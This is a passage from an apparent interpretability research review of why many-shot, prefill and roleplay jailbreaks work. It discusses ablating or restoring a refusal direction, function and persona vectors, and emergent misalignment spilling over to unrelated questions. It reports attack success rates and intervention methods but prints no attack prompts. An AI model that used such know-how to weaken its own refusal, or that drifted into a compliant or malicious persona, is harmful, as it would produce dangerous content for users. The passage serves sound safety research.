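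A toy model with invented numbers shows how to read the results. Let p be the refusal projection and s any other effect of the demonstrations:

log-odds of compliance = 2 − 2p + s

With no demonstrations, p is 3 and s is 0. The log-odds are −4, so the model complies with 2% of harmful requests. The compliance rate under a long prompt depends on what the demonstrations change:

| Effect of the demonstrations | Unedited | Ablated (p = 0) | Restored (p = 3) |
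|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 2% | 88% | 2% |
| p falls to 1 | 50% | 88% | 2% |
| p falls to 1 and s rises to 1.5 | 82% | 97% | 8% |
| p stays at 3 and s rises to 4 | 50% | 99.8% | 50% |
| p stays at 3 but its weight falls from 2 to 2/3 | 50% | 88% | 50% |

If the demonstrations only lower p from 3 to 1, compliance rises from 2% to 50%. Ablating the direction then gives 88% compliance with or without the demonstrations, and restoring p to 3 returns compliance to 2%. If the demonstrations also separately add 1.5 to the log-odds of compliance, they raise compliance after ablation from 88% to 97%, and restoring p lowers compliance only to 8%. In this second case, restoration removes 4 of the 5.5 units of log-odds that the demonstrations added, so the refusal direction accounts for 73% of their effect.

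Ablation alone can't show that the projection fell. Suppose the demonstrations leave p at 3 but make later layers respond to it less. Compliance rises to 50%, and ablation gives 88% at both counts, just as it would if p had fallen. But restoration changes nothing, because p is already at 3. Zhong and Li's compliance persona may work this way, since it seems to stop the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed.

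### Why the comparison needs log-odds

In the toy model, the separate effect is 1.5 both with and without ablation, but it raises compliance by 32 percentage points in the unedited model, from 50% to 82%, and by only 9 points after ablation. Someone who compared these percentages would conclude that most of the effect works through the refusal direction, although none of it does.

Log-odds remove the distortion, but data are still scarce near the ceiling. With one answer to each of 100 requests, the standard error in log-odds is about 0.3 for a rate of 88% and about 0.6 for a rate of 97%. The two rates differ by 1.5 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.7, so a separate effect of 0.5 would go unnoticed. With 1,000 requests, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.2.

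The model may also never give a harmful answer to some requests, for example because it lacks the knowledge. If that is true of 10% of the requests, the ablated rates become 79% and 87%, and the apparent shift in log-odds falls from 1.5 to 0.6. Sampling many answers to each request and calculating log-odds request by request would reveal this problem.

Researchers can also avoid the ceiling by holding the projection at an intermediate value instead of removing it. With p held at 1 in the toy model, compliance is 50% with no demonstrations and 82% when s is 1.5. Any rise while p stays fixed must come from something other than a lower projection, and a rise of 32 points is easy to detect. Researchers could repeat this at several values of p to test whether the two influences add.

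### Where to intervene, and how far

Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every position. In a many-shot prompt, this would also change how the model processes the demonstrations, which might change s. A second version should therefore ablate only from the template tokens after the target request.

Those template tokens are also the best place to restore the projection, because they are identical with and without demonstrations. Response tokens differ, since without demonstrations the model writes a refusal, and its projections there partly reflect the wording of that refusal. If the projection is restored at only one layer, later layers can undo the change. Restoring every layer to its own zero-demonstration value prevents this but interferes with more of the computation.

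Ablation also assumes that a projection of zero is neutral, which it may not be. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) studied ablation at the last layer, where they could derive its exact effect on the next token. In Llama-3.2 3B, 86% of answers to harmful requests still opened with a refusal after ablation. The activations share a large common component that overlaps with the refusal direction, so their mean cosine with the direction was 0.32 for harmful prompts and −0.28 for harmless ones. Setting both to zero moves harmful prompts only part of the way to the harmless level and moves harmless prompts away from it. Removing the overlap from the direction before ablating raised attack success from 10% to 57%.

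A long prompt could change this common component, and ablation would then remove a different amount at each demonstration count for reasons unrelated to refusal. It would be safer to set the projection to its average for harmless requests that follow a prompt of the same length.

Researchers also need to check that the edited model still writes coherent text. Ordinary last-layer ablation made half of Gemma 2 9B's outputs collapse into repetition. Two standard safety classifiers scored such text in opposite directions, and Dang and Ngo found that this could create a spurious effect of 46 percentage points. Very long prompts can cause gibberish even without an edit, so a many-shot experiment should count fluent answers separately.

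### Random directions and function vectors

Random directions are too easy a control here too. Ablating one left attack success within two percentage points of its unedited level in the three models that Dang and Ngo tested, while ablating the refusal direction raised it from 11.7% to 51.2% in Qwen2.5 7B. A harder control is a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts without driving refusal. Dang and Ngo found a good candidate by fitting a direction to separate the two as well as possible. It was the best detector they tested, but ablating it gave attack success rates of only 2.9% to 23.8%.

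For restoration, the control should move the activation by the same distance in a random direction. This disturbs the activation much more than ablating a random direction does, and that disturbance alone can stop a jailbreak.

Researchers could test the task account with function vectors, which encode a demonstrated task. They could build one from harmful demonstrations, ablate it under the long prompt, and measure both compliance and the refusal projection p. If compliance falls while p stays low, the task representation contributes to compliance in some way other than lowering p. If compliance falls and p returns to its original value, the task representation probably lowered p. Because a function vector may itself contain a component along the refusal direction, the experiment should also ablate a version without that component.

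### Demonstrations combined with persona steering

Bigelow and colleagues varied demonstrations and steering together, but for personas instead of refusal. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Three sets concerned psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two concerned kinds of moral nihilism. They chose 25 demonstration counts from 0 to 128, sampled 100 sequences at each, and steered Llama-3.1 8B at layer 12 with a range of strengths. Their final formula is:

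log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of demonstrations, and the other letters are fitted constants. (An earlier equation in the paper has a sign reversed, which would make demonstrations reduce the behaviour.) Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point, the number of demonstrations at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not:

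N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the crossover comes at 6² = 36 demonstrations. Steering towards the persona with m = 1 lowers it to 4² = 16, and steering away with m = −1 raises it to 8² = 64.

The fit is impressive, with a correlation of 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fitting and 0.97 between predicted and observed crossover points. Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1 70B gave similar overall results. However, every fit included all the demonstration counts, so the test shows that the formula can fill in missing steering strengths, not that it can predict the effect of longer prompts. A correlation between probabilities can also be high despite a moderate interaction between steering and demonstrations, especially when many of the probabilities are close to 1. At large steering strengths, the formula failed and the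 model's answers drifted towards 50%, even with long prompts.

Even perfect additivity would not show how the demonstrations work, because steering can offset them by whatever route they act. In the toy model, adding k to the refusal projection gives:

2 − 2(p + k) + s = (2 − 2p + s) − 2k

Steering contributes −2k whether the demonstrations lowered p or raised s. Distinguishing the two requires fixing the projection, but Bigelow and colleagues only added vectors, so their results don't show which happened.

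Refusal may not behave like a persona either. In their experiment, the model chose between two short answers to a harmless question. A harmful request calls for a long answer that safety training has taught the model to withhold, and refusal might change suddenly at a threshold instead of smoothly as effects add up. Persona steering could also affect refusal directly. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines vectors made by the same general method and reports that they changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, and that removing their refusal component only partly restored safety. If a persona vector made a model more compliant, that alone would not show whether it had acted on the refusal direction or on something else.

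In an exploratory analysis, Bigelow and colleagues computed persona vectors with demonstrations in the prompt and found that the cosine similarity with the original vector dropped suddenly after the first demonstration. A refusal direction extracted from isolated requests might likewise be a poor match for long prompts. Researchers could extract a second direction from harmful and harmless requests that follow the same demonstrations, and check whether they reach the same conclusion with both.

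### Interventions on few-shot prompts

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* includes the closest steering test on harmful demonstrations. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 requests on which the few-shot prompt had succeeded and subtracted the vector for one kind of jailbreak at a time. Every vector built from an effective jailbreak, including the few-shot prompt's own, cut the few-shot prompt's success rate from 100% to zero.

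The controls weaken this evidence for a shared mechanism. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the few-shot prompt's success rate at 65% on Vicuna 13B and 70% on Vicuna 7B, but at only 15% on Qwen1.5 14B and 5% on MPT 7B. The few-shot prompt was unusually fragile on MPT 7B, where the other jailbreaks still succeeded 45% to 100% of the time after the same random vector was subtracted. Subtracting a vector for translating the request into Italian also reduced the few-shot prompt's success to zero in all three models where the researchers tried it, although translation barely worked as a jailbreak in those models.

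The prompt called for structured output in the style of its examples, and a disturbance might break that pattern without restoring refusal. The researchers note that jailbreak vectors mostly produced direct refusals, while random vectors sometimes produced answers that no longer addressed the question. A many-shot experiment should therefore report refusals separately from other failed attacks. With only 20 requests per cell, the differences between models are uncertain.

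Dang and Ngo amplified the refusal direction under four jailbreak templates, multiplying the existing projection instead of adding a fixed amount. On Gemma 2 9B, with multipliers of 2.5 to 4, attack success was 0% to 16% for three templates, including one they call few-shot compliance, but 54% to 69% for the fourth, which casts the model as an evil confidant. Without the edit, attack success averaged 34.8% across the four templates. The edit also raised refusals of harmless requests in one test set from 36% to between 48% and 63%.

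Multiplying the projection onto the refusal direction can strengthen refusal only if the projection is still positive. If the few-shot template had reduced it to zero, amplification would have had no effect, and if the template had made it negative, amplification would have weakened refusal further. So if amplification kept attack success low, some refusal signal must have survived at the last layer. This is consistent with the template only partly suppressing the signal, or with something else overriding it.

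Two other measurements in the study support suppression. All eight jailbreak templates lowered the refusal projection, although they moved the activations in rather different directions overall. The average shift from plain harmful requests to jailbreaks, calculated from a separate set of templates, also pointed partly against the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.72 in Qwen2.5 7B, −0.30 in Llama-3.1 8B and −0.82 in Gemma 2 9B. Squaring each cosine gives the share of the shift's squared length that lies along the refusal direction, about 52%, 9% and 67% respectively. Llama's low share is a reason not to generalise from one model.

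Dang and Ngo's work also suggests that the many-shot drift Chen and colleagues measured may run along axes close to a refusal direction. In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the two models in Chen and colleagues' plots, the main axis of variation across harmful and harmless prompts at the last layer had a cosine of 0.99 with the difference-in-means direction. Ablating that direction raised attack success in both models. Whether the drift axes are close to a refusal direction depends on the layer and the prompts, though, and the drift still needs a causal test.

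*Furina* (2026) reports an experiment that suppressed the refusal direction under an attack, but the attack used rewritten requests instead of demonstrations. In Llama-2 7B, suppression lowered the direction's activation for every kind of rewrite but had essentially no effect on attack success for semantic rewrites. Those rewrites may have already removed whatever protection the direction offered, or something else may have limited success, such as vague or useless answers. The result is ambiguous without a restoration test.

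*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) uses ablation to simulate a jailbreak during safety training, on the grounds that jailbreak prompts lower the cosine similarity between a model's activations and the refusal direction. This may be a sensible way to prepare a model for the worst case, but no one has tested whether a many-shot prompt does the same thing as ablation.

### Restoring refusal after a forced opening

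*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) reports a series of interventions on the prefill attack, in which the attacker starts the model's answer with an affirmative phrase and the model continues from there. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the attack cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The forced words come after the request, so they can't alter the activations at the request itself, where the model still represented the request as harmful.

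Kwon then tried to bring refusal back by adding a harmfulness direction at layer 12. The results depended on where the direction went in:

| Positions | Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 1 | 48% | 12% |
| Response only | 1.5 | 74% | 28% |
| All positions | 1 | 58% | 40% |

At a strength of 2, the response-only edit made the output collapse. A wider search over layers and strengths, with the direction added at all positions, found no setting that restored refusal selectively. The best setting made the model refuse 83% of harmful requests but also 40% of harmless ones. Adding the direction at all positions seems to make a harmless request look harmful to the model.

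Kwon also tested 24 random vectors of the same length. They restored refusal to 14% on average, so the harmfulness direction had an effect beyond disruption. But individual random vectors ranged from 0% to 60%, so an experiment with only one could easily have used a vector that worked better than the harmfulness direction.

Replacing whole activations was even more misleading. When Kwon replaced the activation at the start of the response with the average for harmful requests, refusal returned to 100%, but it also did so with the average for harmless requests. The replacement broke the forced continuation, and the model then refused regardless of what the new activation represented. A many-shot experiment that restores whole activations would need the same control, using the average for harmless requests.

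A better test used the average difference between the model's activations when it refuses a plain request and when it complies under the attack. Kwon computed this vector on 260 requests and added it during the first half of the responses to 100 new ones. Refusal rose to 74%, compared with 0% for a random vector, while refusal of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The full difference worked better than the harmfulness direction alone, but it also contains everything else that differs between writing a refusal and writing an answer, including the words, so it may partly work by making the model continue a refusal.

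The same idea would suit many-shot prompts if researchers took the vector from the template tokens, before the model has written anything. Let v be the average activation without demonstrations minus the average with them. It splits into two parts:

v = (v·r)r + [v − (v·r)r]

If demonstrations move the activation from (4, 1) to (1, 5) and the refusal direction is r = (1, 0), then the vector that reverses the shift is v = (3, −4). Its part along r is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, −4). Adding each part separately to the activation under demonstrations would show whether the three lost units of projection are enough to restore refusal or whether the remainder has more effect. If (3, 0) restores refusal about as well as all of v and (0, −4) has little effect, that would be good evidence for the refusal-suppression account.

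The timing of an intervention may matter as much as its direction. Kwon found that adding the harmfulness direction over the first half of the response restored refusal to 42%, about as much as adding it over the whole response. Adding it over the second half restored it to only 6%, even at double strength. This fits the late refusal signals in *HARC*. After a many-shot prompt, the model's own compliant opening could have the same effect as a forced one. Restoring the projection after that opening might then fail even if the demonstrations had worked by lowering it.

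Kwon also blocked attention from the early response to the forced words, and refusal rose from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention to other text was blocked, refusal was 1%. In a base model of the same size, with no safety training, the same edit reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. So the forced opening seems to work mainly because language models continue the text they are given, whether or not they have a refusal mechanism to suppress. Demonstrations might work the same way. Researchers could test this in both base and chat models by blocking attention to the demonstrations from the response alone, then from both the target request and the response. The first edit would preserve any change the demonstrations made to the request's representation, so the comparison would show how much the model relies on the demonstrations while writing.

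These were mostly models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and steering has worked better elsewhere. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) amplifies the refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba, a model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Attack success fell from 98.0% to 5.0% for prefix injection, which also aims for an affirmative opening, from 81.5% to 30.0% for persona roleplay, and from 87.0% to 16.5% for fictional framing. A gate turned steering on or off once per prompt, which may explain much of the contrast with Kwon's results, because a gate can leave harmless prompts unsteered even if the direction itself is unselective. The gated result shows that the refusal direction is useful for control, but it is weak evidence about whether the attack had suppressed that direction.

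### Restoring refusal under roleplay

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (August 2026), Chowdhury, Chang and Li report the closest experiment to restoring what a jailbreak removes. They placed harmful requests in four roleplay scripts, such as a red-team exercise and a historical case analysis. Across four models and two benchmarks, average refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% for plain requests to 0–10.4% with the scripts.

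They also wrote a harmless counterpart to each request and measured the difference between the average activations for the two sets. In the late layers, roleplay preserved 75% to 80% of this difference along its original direction at the request. At the template tokens just before the answer, it preserved only 9% to 14% where roleplay had ended refusal, and 26% to 30% where the model still refused. The model apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but much less of the distinction reached the point where it began to answer. For most models, the plain requests came with a system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, which could explain part of the change. Gemma 2 9B had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

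To repair the contrast, Chowdhury and colleagues added back the part that roleplay had removed:

repair = contrast without roleplay − contrast with roleplay

If the contrast was (4, 0) without roleplay and (1, 1) with it, the repair is the difference, (3, −1). In the best settings, adding the repair at the template tokens restored refusal on 100% of the requests that roleplay had stopped the model from refusing. Ablating the original contrast stopped refusal on up to 96.8% of harmful requests without roleplay.

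Those maximum figures probably overstate the effect, because the researchers computed and tested the vectors on the same requests and searched over layers and strengths. A repair with a strength above one also adds back more than the roleplay removed, so it amounts to ordinary steering. More importantly, they ablated the contrast only in plain requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether roleplay would still raise compliance after ablation. A many-shot version would need to establish that.

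Later experiments used new requests and edited the activations associated with separate parts of the script. Adding a fictional scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by a further 12.4. When Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the template-token activations towards their average without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model. But the edit increased refusals of harmless requests too, by 33.5 points in Llama-3.1 8B and by 87.4 points in Gemma 2 9B. Especially in Gemma, the edit seems to have caused refusal in general, so the fall in harmful compliance is weak evidence that it reversed the jailbreak's specific effect.

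In Llama-3.1 8B, the researchers recorded the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 without the scenario and copied them into the run with it. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, and replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not reproduce the effect. Copying outputs from the run with the scenario into the run without it raised compliance by only 20.5 points. For the closing instructions, the same two swaps on three heads in layer 12 lowered compliance by 29.5 points and raised it by only 1.2. A component can therefore be important to a jailbreak without being able to cause one alone.

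If restoring the refusal projection stops a many-shot attack, a low projection was necessary for the model to comply under those conditions. But the demonstrations might also have needed to do something else, such as cue a task. Lowering the projection by the same amount in a plain request would test whether the drop is enough on its own.

Chowdhury and colleagues' head replacements would also work on many-shot prompts, because the same request ends with the same template tokens with or without demonstrations before it. A researcher could copy each head's output from the run without demonstrations into the many-shot run, then measure compliance and the projection onto the refusal direction. If the replacements that restore refusal also restore the projection, the demonstrations probably affect the refusal direction through those heads. If refusal returns while the projection stays low, the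 heads affect refusal in some other way.

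## Evidence for a learned task and for a changed persona

Demonstrations elicited insults in reply to harmless questions, which showed that examples can change more than refusal. The task account and the persona account are proposed explanations of what else changes. Good experiments support both, but most of those experiments used harmless tasks, fine-tuning or prompts without demonstrations.

### How researchers find a function vector

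Todd and colleagues first built a crude function vector by averaging GPT-J's activations at the last token of many prompts that demonstrated antonyms. When they added this average at layer 12 while the model read a new word with no examples, the model gave the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. The average therefore contained something that triggers the task, along with everything else those prompts had in common.

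To isolate the task, they used causal mediation, which tests whether one component carries an effect by changing only that component:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples and record each attention head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short" and the model can't infer the rule.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measure how much the right answer gains.
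4. Repeat this for every head over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average gains.

The gain in step 3 is:

effect of head h = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, h replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

If replacing one head raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 16%, that head's effect is 0.06. Summing the average outputs of ten of GPT-J's 448 heads was enough to build a function vector. Those heads attended mostly to the answers in the examples.

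Adding the vector about a third of the way through the network raised GPT-J's accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39.1% to 90.8%. In Llama 2 70B, it raised accuracy on prompts with no examples from 8.2% to 83.8%. When GPT-J completed an ordinary sentence about what a word means, the antonym vector raised the share of antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%. These tests included only words that the model got right with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

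The function vector had much less effect in late layers, which suggests that it starts a computation instead of supplying the answer directly. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction for Llama-3 8B came from a similar depth to the layers where the vector had more effect. If harmful demonstrations produce a function vector there, it could influence refusal while the model is still computing whether to refuse.

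### How the examples combine

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured what each example contributes to a prompt's function vector, mainly using Gemma 2 2B and prompts of three, five or ten examples. For each example, they blocked the last token's attention to all the others and recorded the resulting function vector. A weighted sum of these single-example vectors closely matched the full prompt's vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding this sum to a prompt without examples recovered most of the full vector's effect on accuracy. A brief check on two tasks suggested that this still holds at 20 examples.

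A weighted sum doesn't have to keep growing as a prompt gets longer, because a head's attention weights add up to one. Suppose that a head gives each demonstration one unit of attention before this scaling and gives the rest of the prompt ten units. With n demonstrations, their share is n/(n + 10):

| Demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention | 9% | 29% | 62% | 86% | 96% |

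The numbers are invented, but any head that works this way will produce a task signal that rises quickly and then levels off. Harmful demonstrations could therefore have diminishing returns without any change to refusal. This mechanism alone can't explain the sudden jump in compliance that Kim and colleagues found when the context window was nearly full.

Wang and colleagues also built prompts in which two-thirds of the examples fitted more than one task. The heads attended more to the examples that fitted only one. This preference grew stronger when the examples could draw on information from earlier ones. It disappeared when the researchers gave the ambiguous examples the attention keys of unambiguous ones. (Keys are the vectors that determine how much attention a token attracts.)

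This preference may explain why varied demonstrations worked better in Anil and colleagues' experiments. A compliant answer to a request for discriminatory text fits both "answer every request" and "write prejudiced text", but demonstrations on other topics fit only the first.

Some task heads work against the correct answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three small Pythia models that had to infer from four examples a rule for labelling pairs of numbers. Some heads, called writers, supported the right label, while others, called cancellers, suppressed it. Disabling the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type.

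In the smallest model, on one type of rule, disabling the writers reduced the log-probability advantage of the right label by 0.25, and disabling the cancellers increased it by 0.29. Disabling both groups barely changed it. So if researchers disabled every task head under a many-shot jailbreak and compliance didn't change, that wouldn't show that the task representation was irrelevant. They would also need to identify the heads using harmful demonstrations, because a group of heads that acted as cancellers on one type of rule helped the model produce correct antonyms.

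These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and no chat training, and the smallest got only 54.6% of the two-choice questions right before the intervention. The method is more useful for jailbreak research than the exact numbers. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar opposition on harmful requests in a jailbreak without demonstrations, between heads that promote continuing the text and heads that promote safety.

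### A function vector from harmful demonstrations

No one seems to have published a function vector extracted from harmful demonstrations. The few-shot vector in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* is similar, but it is a difference between whole activations and includes the effect of the instructions around the examples.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tests another near equivalent, a "jailbreak vector" equal to the average activation for harmful prompts that the model answered minus the average for those it refused. Adding it to refused prompts raised compliance substantially, in some cases from 0% to 100%. Subtracting it from prompts that had bypassed refusal often cut compliance from 100% to almost zero. However, the vector contains whatever distinguishes answered prompts from refused ones, and a lower refusal signal would be an obvious part of that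 difference.

Whole activations also change simply because a prompt contains more examples. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gave models sequences generated by random walks and found that going from no examples to several shifted the hidden states along a "shot vector", which differed from the task vector. Comparing 64 harmful demonstrations with none would therefore include some of the effect of having 64 examples of any kind, which is another reason to use harmless demonstrations as the control.

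Causal mediation would avoid some of these problems, but researchers would have to decide what counts as a shuffled prompt. They could swap the answers among harmful requests, so that every answer is still compliant but no longer fits its request. This would identify heads that match answers to questions, which may have little to do with refusal. They could instead replace the answers with refusals, which would identify heads that carry the difference between complying and refusing. That comparison is closer to the question, but it favours heads that affect the refusal signal. Using both would show how much the result depends on the choice. Researchers would also have to measure the log-odds of a compliant answer instead of the probability of one correct word.

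If adding the resulting vector to a bare harmful request made the model comply, that would show that a representation built from the demonstrations is enough to produce compliance without their text or length. This would be the best evidence yet for the task account, but two explanations would remain possible.

First, the vector might work by lowering the refusal projection. Removing its component along the refusal direction tests this. For example, if the vector is (−2, 6) and the refusal direction is (1, 0), the removal leaves (0, 6). If (0, 6) still produces compliance while the refusal projection stays high in every later layer, the vector doesn't work by lowering that projection. If compliance disappears, the vector was acting mainly through the refusal direction.

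Second, the demonstrated task might just be "answer the question". Chat models already do this by default, so a vector derived from harmless questions and answers might work just as well. In that case the demonstrations wouldn't need harmful content, and the task account would need to include a reason why a reminder to answer questions overrides refusal.

If the model still refused, that would be weak evidence against the task account, because function vectors have mostly produced answers of only a few tokens. A harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and the model could start refusing at many points.

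### Characters already present in the model

The persona account can be right only if the model can play other characters and examples can make it do so. There is good evidence for both.

Researchers usually find a persona vector with a method that Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe it. One set of prompts asks the model to show a trait, such as malice, and another asks for the opposite. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. The vector is then the difference between two averages, taken over all the tokens of the remaining answers:

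persona vector = mean(answers with the trait) − mean(answers with the opposite)

A persona vector is computed by a subtraction similar to the one that gives a refusal direction, but the activations come from text the model has written. The vector may therefore capture some of the wording of malicious answers as well as the disposition behind them. Adding the vector during generation tests whether it can produce the trait.

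Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at successive points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training. They kept changing afterwards, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, but even early ones could steer the finished chat model. The model thus represents malicious behaviour long before any safety training, and safety training doesn't erase that representation. This supports the persona account, because the demonstrations would only have to bring out a character that already exists.

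Examples can also change the identity a model adopts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 facts about one of 15 historical figures. The share of answers in which the model adopted that figure's identity rose with the number of facts, reaching an average of 50.4% at 32. This average combines rates of 80% to 100% for the more famous figures with 0% for obscure ones. When a system prompt assigned the identity, the model adopted it every time.

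Even when the model fully adopted the character's identity, its internal representation of what is true did not shift to match the character. Similarly, a model shown harmful demonstrations might answer as a character with no objection to the request while still representing the request as harmful. However, the facts described a person, whereas harmful demonstrations show only an assistant's answers, so it is less clear whether 32 demonstrations suggest any particular character.

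### Spillover to unrelated questions

The persona account's most distinctive prediction is spillover to harmless questions. Suppose a user asks how to make friends in a new country after many harmful demonstrations. A model playing a malicious character might give malicious advice, but weaker refusal or a narrow learned task, such as explaining how to make weapons, should not change the answer.

Emergent misalignment is when training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers first found it in fine-tuned models, where the evidence for a persona is strongest. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted a set of persona directions from Qwen2.5 14B before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal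 number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning on bad examples works through a persona, but demonstrations in a prompt may work differently.

Liu and colleagues tested demonstrations directly by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the same harmful advice either as past answers or as documents. The advice concerned risky finance or extreme sports, with ten separate sets of eight examples for each topic. When the advice appeared as past answers, the model gave coherent but misaligned answers to 30.6% of 64 questions for finance and 32.3% for sports, compared with less than 1% when it appeared as documents.

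Some of the 64 questions were about money or physical danger, where bad advice might carry over without any change of character, so Liu and colleagues removed every question about finance, physical risk, health, crime or vulnerable people. On the remaining 35, which covered subjects such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing, the rates were still 28.6% and 31.4%. Human raters who didn't know which prompts had produced the answers confirmed the gap between demonstrations and documents.

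A written description of a misaligned persona, with no examples, had a similar effect to demonstrations. In a separate experiment with one set of examples per topic, demonstrations produced misaligned answers to 41.4% of the questions for finance and 23.4% for sports, while the description produced 68.8% and 42.2%. This fits the view that the demonstrations suggest a character, though two prompts can produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

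The rate of misaligned answers depended on how the prompt presented the advice. When the prompt labelled the financial examples as negative, none of the answers were misaligned. When it presented them as a log of the assistant's earlier answers, 3.9% were misaligned, and adding an instruction to continue in the same style and attitude raised this to 52.3%. The same instruction after safe advice produced no misaligned answers. Gemini's misaligned answers therefore required both harmful content and a cue to treat it as behaviour to continue.

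Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following also predicts this pattern. The task "give reckless advice", for example, applies to almost any question, so spillover can rule out a narrow task but not a broad one.

They searched the activations of another model, gpt-oss-20B, and found a direction that distinguished prompts asking the model to continue harmful advice. Steering along it gave no evidence that it caused the misalignment. Subtracting it lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but random control directions gave rates of 6% to 22%. Adding it also lowered the rate, to 9.4%. They therefore found no counterpart to Nadaf's result for fine-tuning.

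There are three further reasons to doubt that many-shot jailbreaks work through a malicious persona.

- **The demonstrations are different.** Liu and colleagues paired ordinary questions with bad advice. A many-shot jailbreak pairs harmful requests with the help the user asked for, which suggests an obliging assistant more than a malicious one.
- **More examples weakened the effect.** With two to eight financial examples, about 40% of Gemini's coherent answers were misaligned. The rate fell to 27% with 16 and 8% with 64, as refusals increased. This test used only one set of examples, so their content or the length of the prompt could be responsible. But if the decline is real, the effect fades at lengths where Anil and colleagues' attack was getting stronger.
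- **Most models showed no clear spillover.** Liu and colleagues found an effect in Grok 4.1 and a weaker one in Kimi K2.5, but none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples.

Results from Qwen2.5 7B allow a rough comparison of the two effects. With eight examples of financial advice, 2.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 2.0% when the advice appeared as documents. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 32 harmful demonstrations led the same model to answer between 22% and 40% of harmful requests. The number and type of examples differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but demonstrations seem able to make this model comply without making it broadly malicious.

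A better test would put the 35 unrelated questions after an actual many-shot jailbreak and measure both spillover and harmful compliance at each number of demonstrations. High compliance with no spillover would be strong evidence against a malicious persona, but not against a merely compliant one.

### A persona that lowers the refusal signal

The persona and refusal-suppression accounts would both be right if demonstrations weakened refusal by changing the character the model plays. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer the most striking evidence for this link.

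Researchers prepared jailbreak prompts in advance, then changed only the target model's system prompt. Five system prompts described ordinary personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. None was meant to affect safety. With one kind of attack, the success rate on Llama-2 13B ranged from 6% with the agreeable persona to 38% with the open one, compared with 14% with no persona. On Llama-2 7B, the conscientious persona raised success from 2% to 58%. Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded under any persona, so the personas only changed how well an existing attack worked.

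Park and colleagues then measured activations in Llama-2 13B just before it answered. They fitted a "refusal-related" axis and calculated the activations' average projection onto it under each persona. At layer 16, the middle layer they tested, this average correlated with the attack's success rate (r = 0.983).

That figure appears to rest on only five points, one for each persona. A correlation of 0.983 across five points gives the reported p-value of 0.003, whereas six points would give about 0.0004. The rank correlation of 0.900 at another layer is also possible with five untied points but not with six. The main text gives r = 0.94, apparently with the no-persona condition included. With five points, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the 0.983 correlation runs from 0.76 to almost 1.

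The choice of axis is a bigger problem. Park and colleagues trained a classifier to separate successful from failed jailbreaks, using 50 requests under each of the same six conditions. The resulting axis will tend to give a higher average in conditions where more jailbreaks succeed, and it has not been causally tested as a refusal direction.

For example, suppose that every success projects at +2 and every failure at −2. The average for a persona with success rate s is then:

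2s − 2(1 − s) = 4s − 2

A 6% success rate gives −1.76 and a 38% rate gives −0.48. All the personas lie on a straight line with a correlation of exactly 1, whatever caused the successes. The researchers tested the classifier on held-out requests, which guards against overfitting but doesn't remove this connection.

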